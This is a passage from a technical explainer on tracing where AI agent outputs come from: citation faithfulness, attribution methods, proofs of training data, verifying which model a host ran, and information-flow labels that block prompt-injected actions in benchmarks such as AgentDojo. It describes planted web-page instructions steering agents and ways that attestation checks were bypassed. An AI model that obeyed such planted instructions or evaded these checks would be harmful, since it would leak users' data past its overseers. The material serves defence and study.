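Even an accurate source line in a memory's text has limited effect on a model. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories that didn't name a source, the agents took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the text reduced this to 40.5%, while putting a correct label in a separate field reduced it to 5.8%.

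Labels also worked when the system had to assign them itself. A model identified the message behind each memory, and ordinary code converted the sender's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of authorized tasks completed went from 139 to 140. With 350 cases, the true failure rate could still be just under 1%.

### In the prompt, cited, or used

Suppose the sentence about Harbour Foods had ended with "(price list, May 2026)". An auditor could then investigate three separate claims:

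- **The price list was in the prompt.** The harness's log can prove this.
- **The email cites the price list.** The email's text proves this.
- **The sentence depended on the price list.** Neither the log nor the citation proves this, because the model could have taken the price from elsewhere and added a citation that seemed to fit.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often citations misstate where a claim came from. They gave models questions with retrieved passages, then replaced a date or other number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on its *weights*, the internal numbers that store what a model learned in training.

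Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the model's weights. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. The rates depend on how far the altered number is from the true one. For one model, 4.6% of claims came from the weights when dates were shifted by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they were shifted by more than a century.

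Editing the passages is also easy to get wrong. An early version of the test changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

The largest of the six models had 14 billion parameters, and all of them are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. A model's weights are also much less likely to contain a customer's private price than the date of a public event. For the support email, confusion between row 17 and entry 12 is the more likely problem.

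### Removing passages and measuring the change

*Context attribution* methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. It needs one model evaluation per part, so 43 for the support email, or thousands if the auditor wants a score for every token.

It fails when two parts contain the same information. Suppose the model gives the Harbour Foods price with these invented probabilities:

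| Prompt | Probability of "€18,000" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 |
| Without row 17 | 0.88 |
| Without entry 12 | 0.87 |
| Without either | 0.05 |

Removing row 17 and entry 12 together makes the disclosure very unlikely. But leave-one-out removes only one at a time and scores them 0.02 and 0.03, so both look irrelevant.

A Shapley value, from game theory, is a part's average effect over every possible combination of the other parts. For row 17, it is ((0.87 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.88))/2 = 0.42, and for entry 12 it is 0.43. By this measure, both parts matter. But 43 parts have about 8.8 trillion possible combinations, so practical methods have to approximate the values.

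ContextCite, a widely used method from 2024, removes random combinations of parts of the model's input and fits a simple formula to the results. It needs full access to the probabilities the model assigns to its output, and *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization (2025)* reports running it on a local machine for that reason. A company can't use ContextCite if it rents its model from a service that hides those probabilities.

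In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores for a long prompt with far fewer evaluations. For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. With ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times a constant. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and its guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. The researchers tested it on a model with one billion parameters. When two parts of the prompt repeat each other, the estimates are misleading in the same way as exact leave-one-out scores.

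### How accurate the methods are

Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on their six models, using the edited passages to determine the right answers. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random claim from the weights above a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
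| How the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change, averaged over the sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| The model's relative confidence in answers with and without passages | 1 | 0.46 |

They also ran ContextCite on one model, with 64 random removals per claim. It scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

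The usual way to verify a citation is to check whether the cited passage supports the claim, but this check failed even when the passage contradicted the claim. In one model, 35 claims came from the weights rather than the edited passages. None of them matched the number in the passages, yet the checker gave them higher support scores on average than claims that did come from the passages.

The best methods mostly detect facts the model could already produce without the passages. One model could produce the right number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the edited passage anyway. At best, 45% of the claims flagged in these tests had come from the model's weights. If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed error, flagging is worthwhile only when more than 50% of flags are correct. If a missed error is five times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1/6, or about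 17%, so flagging can be worthwhile.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four context attribution methods. They trained models on one set of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions accompanied by three passages from those texts and three from texts the models hadn't seen. The best method told the two kinds of passage apart 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

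These methods can still find useful passages. With the largest model, the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM were enough to recover the full context's entire gain in accuracy. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 44%, because the other passages could supply some of the same information. The scores can therefore help investigators decide which passages to check first, but the model may still have used a passage that scored low.

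Methods that read a model's internal state haven't solved this problem. *TokenShapley (2025)* combines Shapley values with a search for similar tokens. Trinh and colleagues found that its scores changed little when a model had already learned the information, but it was the method that reached only 52%. Abbas and colleagues did not test methods that read attention, the model's internal weighting of earlier tokens. Those may do better, but they require access to the model's weights, which most customers of commercial AI services don't have.

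### Replaying the disputed email

For a single complaint, an auditor can adapt the edited-passage test. The harness resends the stored prompt to the same model, with €19,500 in row 17 and €21,000 in entry 12. If the new draft says €19,500, the model took the price from the row. The auditor should repeat this perhaps 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. At up to 30 seconds per run, that takes up to ten minutes.

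The original prompt had the same price in both places, so this test shows only which source the model uses when the two differ. The auditor should also remove each source in turn. If the price still appears both times, either source alone is enough to cause the disclosure, and the company has to fix both.

A model may also detect the edits. The 14-billion-parameter model tested by Abbas and colleagues reported the false number but flagged it in about a quarter of cases. Replay works only if the company kept the full prompt, not just its hash, and the provider still offers the same model version.

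Ten minutes is acceptable when investigating a complaint but too long to wait before sending every email. Faster attribution scores are no substitute, because a check that relied on leave-one-out would rate both copies of the Harbour Foods price as irrelevant and allow the email to be sent.

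## Proving which model and training data stand behind an output

Replaying the support agent's prompt helps an auditor only if the replay uses the model that wrote the email. The Harbour Foods price could also have come from the model's training data. Suppose the support company took an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 20,000 of its old support emails. If one of those emails quoted the price, the model may have learned it.

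Suppose also that an outside host runs the fine-tuned model for the company. A chain then connects the training data to the weights, the weights to the model the host ran, and that model to the email's text. Different parties hold the evidence for each link.

### Fingerprints of data and weights

The company can commit to its training data before training starts. It hashes each of the 20,000 emails, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and gives the root to an outside party. Later it can use an inclusion proof of at most 15 hashes to show an auditor that a particular email was in the set.

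It is harder to prove that an email was not in the training data than to prove that it was. An auditor who has a copy of the email with the Harbour Foods price could look for its hash, but won't find it if someone deleted a single space before training. The auditor has to search the text of the training emails, and also needs evidence that the company trained on this set and no other.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Before loading the model, the host recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The comparison fails if anyone has changed even one weight, but a match doesn't show how the signer produced the weights.

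Build attestations cover that step. The in-toto project defines a format for signed statements about how someone made a piece of software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines how far others can rely on them. For the fine-tuning run, the statement would list the hashes of the base weights, the emails and the training code as inputs, and the hash of the new weights as the output. At SLSA's first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the job it runs, so an engineer who controls the training script can't forge the service's signature.

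Even at its third level, SLSA doesn't require the list of inputs to be complete, so a training script could download another thousand emails that never appear in the statement.

### Who vouches for a data set

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published common fields for the descriptions that usually come with data sets, and the standards body OASIS has since taken up the work. The fields include who issued the data, where it came from, how it was collected and which uses the licence permits. A buyer's software can then reject a data set that isn't licensed for AI training.

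Suppose a contractor prepared the support company's emails and signed a description that includes the words "customer prices removed", but five emails still contain prices. The signature is valid because the contractor did sign that description and nobody has changed the data since. The company can use the signature to hold the contractor responsible, but somebody has to look at the emails to find the mistake. A random sample of 500 would include at least one of the five only about 12% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵).

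Descriptions of commercial models' training data are usually much vaguer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). It lists public web pages up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. This description earned Anthropic the point for disclosing how it acquires data, but a customer couldn't use it to check whether a particular document was in the training set.

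### A ledger that several organisations share

To connect a deployed model to its training run and data, Ojewale and colleagues give every data set, model and deployment a permanent identifier, which appears in each related event. An auditor can start from the deployment that produced an output, look up its model version, find the data set used to train it and see who approved that data for training. Their open-source Python library records these events from common training and serving tools. It also has a command for entering approvals and waivers, with the reason and any conditions.

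The host and the base model's developer are unlikely to hand over their internal logs. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. A pointer contains the address of the other organisation's log, the number of an event in it and a few harmless details, such as the model version and the hash of the weights. The support company can store the pointer in its own ledger, and an auditor with the right to see the full log entry can later check whether the pointer matches it.

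The library protects the ledger only with a hash chain, so the ledger still needs an outside anchor. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger also can't establish cause, so it wouldn't prove that an email in the training data led to the disclosure.

### Testing a claim about training data

A signed account of a training run still depends on the signer's honesty. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to test such an account against the weights themselves. They called any protocol that does this a proof of training data. Theirs works as follows:

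1. The trainer hashes every training item, joins the hashes together with a number of its own choice, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r).
2. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data.
3. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
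5. The verifier recomputes the seed and compares the starting weights and the data order with those the trainer reported.
6. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly came just before it.
7. The verifier retrains a few segments between checkpoints and compares the results, allowing for small hardware differences.

The seed prevents a simple forgery in which a trainer presents the finished weights as the random starting point and claims to have used any harmless data set. Because of the seed, changing one email changes the starting weights and the order of all the training data, so the trainer can't choose data to fit weights that already exist.

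The test in step 6 relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. Let L(d, W) be the loss, a measure of how badly the model with weights W predicts text d. The memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − L(d, W)

Suppose the average loss on unseen texts stays at 3.2 over one segment, while the loss on an email falls from 3.2 to 2.9. The email's score then rises from 0 to 0.3, which suggests the trainer used it in that segment.

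The same scores also limit how much of the claimed data the trainer could have skipped. The verifier finds the score increase that 10% of unseen texts fall below. Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that threshold. If 4% of all the texts in a segment fall below it, at most 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%) was missing from training. The true share could be much lower, since some texts the trainer did use also fall below the threshold.

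Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they sampled 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints in between.

Undisclosed extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of a text it has never seen. Retraining a segment reveals the difference, even when the addition was only 5% and came from a different source, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. If the verifier retrains three of 18 segments at random, it has a 90% chance of including at least one with added data when the trainer altered nine, but only a 17% chance when the trainer altered one. A large addition to one segment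 also makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, so a single added email containing a price surely would too.

The protocol has a more serious gap for current agents, because much of the training that makes models good at calling tools is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts it generates during training. Nobody can hash that data in advance, so the seed can't protect against forgery.

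The verifier also sees all the data and weights, which few developers would allow. Later work tries to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports such proofs for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Generating the proof for one 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. The GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues processed about 8.8 billion tokens, or 17 million blocks of that length, so this approach could cover only a tiny sample of a training run.

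The support company can use a cruder method because its fine-tuning run is small. It can give the auditor the base weights, the 20,000 emails and the code, and the auditor can repeat the entire run.

### Matching an output to training text

Proving which data a model was trained on doesn't show which text influenced a particular output. Word-for-word matches are one kind of evidence. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, finds long passages that also appear verbatim in the training data, and displays the source documents within seconds. It can search trillions of tokens, but only because the institute has full access to the data and publishes it.

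The support company can search its own 20,000 emails in the same way. Suppose "Harbour Foods" and "€18,000" appear together in email 8,112. The price could then have come from row 17 of the database result, memory entry 12 or the model's weights. The auditor can replay the prompt without the row and the memory entry. If the price keeps appearing, it almost certainly came from the weights, and the company has to remove email 8,112 from the training data and repeat the fine-tuning.

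Exact matching misses paraphrases, as does the earlier text search of the prompt. It also returns many meaningless matches, since a sentence such as "Thank you for contacting us" may appear in thousands of training emails.

### Checking which model the host ran

The company knows which weights it sent to the host, but that doesn't show which weights the host used on the day of the email. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers. It could answer with a smaller model, store the weights with fewer digits, skip layers, drop part of a long prompt or resend an old answer to a similar question. Customers can't reliably detect any of this from the text.

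Outside evaluators have the same problem, because their results apply only to the version they tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, participants paid considerable attention to proving which version is running and thought current methods could do it.

A signed receipt from the host can't prove which model and training data produced an output, because the host is the party under suspicion. Stronger evidence can come from the hardware, a mathematical proof or rerunning the model.

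### Hardware attestation

A host can run the model in a protected area of its processor and graphics chip, like the one suggested earlier for the tool gateway. Even the machine's owner can't read this area, and the hardware uses a key that the manufacturer built in to certify which program is running there. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the customer can check this certificate before sending an encrypted prompt that only the certified program can read.

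The certificate covers only the code, so to link the email to a model, the program must also check the hash of the weights before loading them and sign each reply with a key that never leaves the protected area. An auditor can then follow the signatures from the email to the program and from there to the weights.

The model runs much as it normally would, with some added encryption, so of the three methods this one adds the least overhead for the host. The model's size is limited only by the memory of the supported chips. Several small providers already sell attested inference, but they handled at most 0.5% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a large reseller of model access. Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the method. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure model weights as well as users'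 data.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. Miller describes incidents from November 2026 in which one provider had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, the hardware worked correctly, but attackers exploited a flaw in the software running inside the protected area. Volunteers had reviewed that software and noted a missing password, but overlooked the other steps the attackers used. Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation hardware. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

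### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be far easier than performing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where

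- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, as a vector r. Multiplying B by r gives (75, 101), and multiplying A by that gives (277, 629). Multiplying C by r also gives (277, 629), so the claim that C = AB passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 639 and the check would have failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. Current proof systems use more elaborate checks for the same purpose, and the verifier needs a commitment to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

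Producing the proof is computationally demanding because the provider has to commit to every intermediate value. A run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion of these values, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Proving has still become much less demanding. The table compares Solberg's system, Sable, with zkLLM (2024) and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

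| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time to prove one request | 388 seconds | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
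| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

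Proving a model's computation is still much slower than running the model. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program processing the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving program. The two ranges have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving an agent run with 100 model calls of that length would cost about $6.40 and take more than two and a half hours on one GPU.

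A larger obstacle is that these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Quality may suffer little, since the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But a provider can't answer with its usual service and prove the reply afterwards. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. This is unsurprising, because FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one of its test sets. If these differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand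 100-token replies would match throughout.

Proofs also vary in what they cover. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, although an optional setting checks every token of the reply against a looser standard. It doesn't verify random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and the support agent's prompt, which includes a web page and forty customer rows, would probably exceed that limit. Anthropic's researchers used the proof language Lean to verify the protocol mathematically, but not the fast program that customers would use to check proofs.

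Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped. But each proof reveals something about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits the public base model but is risky for the support company's fine-tuned version, whose weights may contain customers' prices.

Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, commits to the ordinary floating-point calculation instead of the whole-number version. It proves only randomly chosen pieces of that calculation, each within a rounding tolerance. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of succeeding even once.

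At the default setting, a provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong in every reply and always pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work 6.6-fold. Song chose the default because common forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the calculation. The main proof so far is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

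### Running the model again

A verifier with the weights can run the stored prompt again and compare the results, but rounding can make them differ even if the model is the same. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers often depends on how many other customers' requests it is processing, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

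Software can fix the order, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, have adopted this approach. A verifier with identical hardware and software can then require an exact match. But *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each give the same answer every time and still differ from each other, so a verifier with different equipment must allow some tolerance.

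*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) introduces a compact way to check which model produced a text. While the model writes, the host records small fingerprints of its intermediate calculations, designed to be unaffected by minor rounding differences. The verifier then runs the finished text through the model the host claims to have used and compares the fingerprints. This takes a fraction of the original computation because the model can process an existing text all at once instead of token by token. In the developers' tests, the method detected every changed model, prompt and number format and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

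Perfect scores in these tests don't rule out subtler changes, because any tolerance wide enough to accept honest rounding also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. The method works for any model, but the verifier needs the equipment to run it, its weights and the full prompt. Methods that compare the choice of tokens also need the random seed. Customers of a closed model can't use any of these methods because they don't have the weights.

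### What the support company can prove

Re-running requests suits the company well because it has its own copy of the fine-tuned weights. It could check a random 1% of the host's replies, plus any that lead to a complaint. If the host answered 5% of requests with a cheaper model, and the check always recognised this, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of exposing it. The company and any auditor it trusts with the weights can confirm the result themselves, but the customer who complained would have to rely on that auditor.

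With a closed commercial model, the company would depend on its provider for much more:

| Link | Own fine-tuned model on an outside host | Closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data to base weights | Developer's word, unless the data is public | Provider's word |
| Support emails to fine-tuned weights | Company can prove it by letting an auditor repeat the run | No such step, unless the provider offers fine-tuning |
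| Weights to running model | Company can re-run samples, or ask the host for attestation | Only the provider can supply attestation or a proof |
| Running model to email | Company's log, plus a re-run | Company's log of the provider's reply |

In the second case, the company's log can prove which prompt it sent and which reply it received, but the model name in that reply remains the provider's claim. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial Claude services, so for now a company that needs stronger evidence has to look for a provider that offers attestation. It should then save each certificate with the event record for the model call, since the provider may have replaced the software and the model by the time someone complains.

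## Checking data labels before an output leaves a trust domain

The harness has only moments to decide whether the support agent's email may leave the trust domain, whereas an auditor can spend ten minutes replaying the agent's prompt. The harness can decide that quickly if it labels each piece of data on arrival, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them against the recipient before it runs the tool call. This method is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s.

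Ordinary permissions can't replace this check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate on whether an agent may use a resource. The support agent is allowed to read the customer database and to send email, so it can pass both gates and still leak data by emailing what it read.

### Labels and how they combine

A label has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which states whether the data comes only from trusted sources. When an agent mixes data, the result needs a label too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the parts as follows:

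- **Readers:** only people who may read both inputs may read the result.
- **Trust:** the result is trusted only if both inputs are.

Suppose employees A, B and C may read a contract, and B, C and D may read a price list. An agent reads both and drafts an email. The email's permitted readers are {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, so the harness refuses to send it to D, even if every word of the draft came from the price list, which D may read.

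This way of combining labels is called the join, written ⊔. It gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both inputs. A set of labels ordered by restrictiveness, in which any two labels have a join, is called a label lattice. (Mathematicians also require an opposite operation, which this purpose doesn't need.) With t for trust and R for the set of readers,

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

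A model's output takes the join of everything in its context:

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages and tool results in the prompt. The rule assumes that any of them may have shaped any sentence.

The rule would have stopped the Harbour Foods disclosure. If the support staff may read all 40 customers' rows and each customer may read only its own, the join of those rows leaves the support staff as the only permitted readers. But the harness would then block the draft from going to any customer, including the one that had asked about its renewal.

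### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues use the labels in two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its arguments come from a trusted context. The second allows data to go only to its permitted readers.

The reader rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. An instruction planted in a web page might make the agent send an email, though only to people allowed to read its contents. The trust rule alone would let the agent send confidential data to anyone if no untrusted text had influenced it, on the assumption that a trusted user wanted the data sent.

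*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if it satisfies either rule. This suits an employee who deliberately sends a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, but it would be dangerous for the support company. If the agent had worked only from trusted database rows, its context would have been trusted, and it could have sent out the Harbour Foods price by mistake, without any attacker. A company that worries about such mistakes should require both rules.

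### How one web page blocks every later action

Suppose an employee asks the agent to look up a client's renewal, check a supplier's published terms, update the account and book a call.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee describes the task | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone | Allowed |
| Agent reads the client's row | Trusted; staff and client | Trusted; staff and client | Allowed |
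| Agent reads the supplier's web page | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; staff and client | Refused |
| Agent reads the team calendar | Trusted; staff | Untrusted; staff | Refused |

The web page may be harmless, but from then on the agent can't update the account or book the call. Reading more trusted data doesn't help, because a join never makes a label less restrictive. Reading the calendar also stops the agent from emailing the client. This buildup of restrictions is called label creep or over-tainting. If the agent saves its notes to memory with their labels, the problem returns the next day.

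### FIDES and hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, limits label creep by keeping restrictive data out of the model's prompt. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For the supplier's web page, this works as follows:

1. The agent fetches the page, and the harness stores the text as *page_1*.
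2. The agent asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the new price from *page_1*. The harness stores the answer as *price_1*, still labelled untrusted.
3. The agent calls the email tool with the client's address and a text that contains *price_1*.
4. The harness replaces the name with the stored price, checks the label of each argument and sends the email if the policy allows it.

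The decision to send the email and the choice of address both came from a trusted context. A policy can require this and still allow untrusted data in the email's text. A planted instruction could make the extracted price wrong, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a tool call.

Variables can protect confidentiality in the same way. If the harness kept each customer's row in its own variable, the check would allow an email to the client containing the client's price and block one containing row 17. But the published tests of FIDES used variables only for untrusted data, so they don't show how well this works.

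Some tasks require the agent to know what a variable contains, such as "Book a call if the supplier has raised its price." The agent may inspect the variable, but doing so adds the variable's label to the context. FIDES can instead restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy can allow actions based on that answer because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction.

The attacker can still decide what that bit is, and several answers together reveal more than one does. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one customer among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A sensible policy would therefore also limit how many answers the agent may request. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

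### Endorsement and declassification

A company sometimes has good reason to relax a label. *Endorsement* lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, an employee might endorse the supplier's page after reading it. *Declassification* permits a specified release of confidential data, as when an employee agrees to send a client's price to the client's accountant.

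*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents. In this language, endorsing data, such as a password, marks it as verified but doesn't allow more people to read it. Endorsement has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse, so the contents of a web page can't cause the page to be marked as verified.

Endorsement can replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. A person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, but a careless endorsement also covers any instruction the person overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving individual calls takes that into account better.

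*Agent libOS* (2026) narrows declassification by allowing a release only once and tying it to the acting agent, the recipient, the exact content, the versions of the source data and the policy in force. If the support agent changed a word after the employee approved the email, it would need a new release.

FLOWSEAL, by contrast, gives part of the decision to a model. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, placed this program between the agent and its tools to check every call that writes or shares data. It labels each record with an owner based on where the record came from. When necessary, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. That model doesn't see the conversation, so nobody can manipulate it through what they say there.

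Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. These are good results, but a check that relies partly on a model's judgement can't guarantee that nothing leaks.

### What FIDES and its successors achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The four columns on the right show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

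| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When data was hidden behind variables, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the model could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. The label checks stopped those attacks as well. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1.

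The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy, though some did influence what the agent wrote. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks on the ordinary agent with label checks and three on FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and excluded them. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as a Slack message without a link, or the attack had changed only the wording of a text.

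The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

FIDES was a starting point, and both models are now old. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues argued that such comparisons flatter the unprotected agent. In practice, many agents ask a person before every consequential action, and the benchmark scores ignore that work. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but tells the model which labels and policies apply. Before it opens a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make next. With o3-mini, they measured:

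| Agent | Tasks completed without any human approval | Approvals needed, all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks when there was no limit on approvals (73.2% against 75.7%). People are also more likely to read requests when there are fewer of them, since users who see too many start to approve them without looking.

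On WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. The tasks were easy for this kind of defence, because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post and never needed to open a variable.

### Fixing the plan before the data arrives

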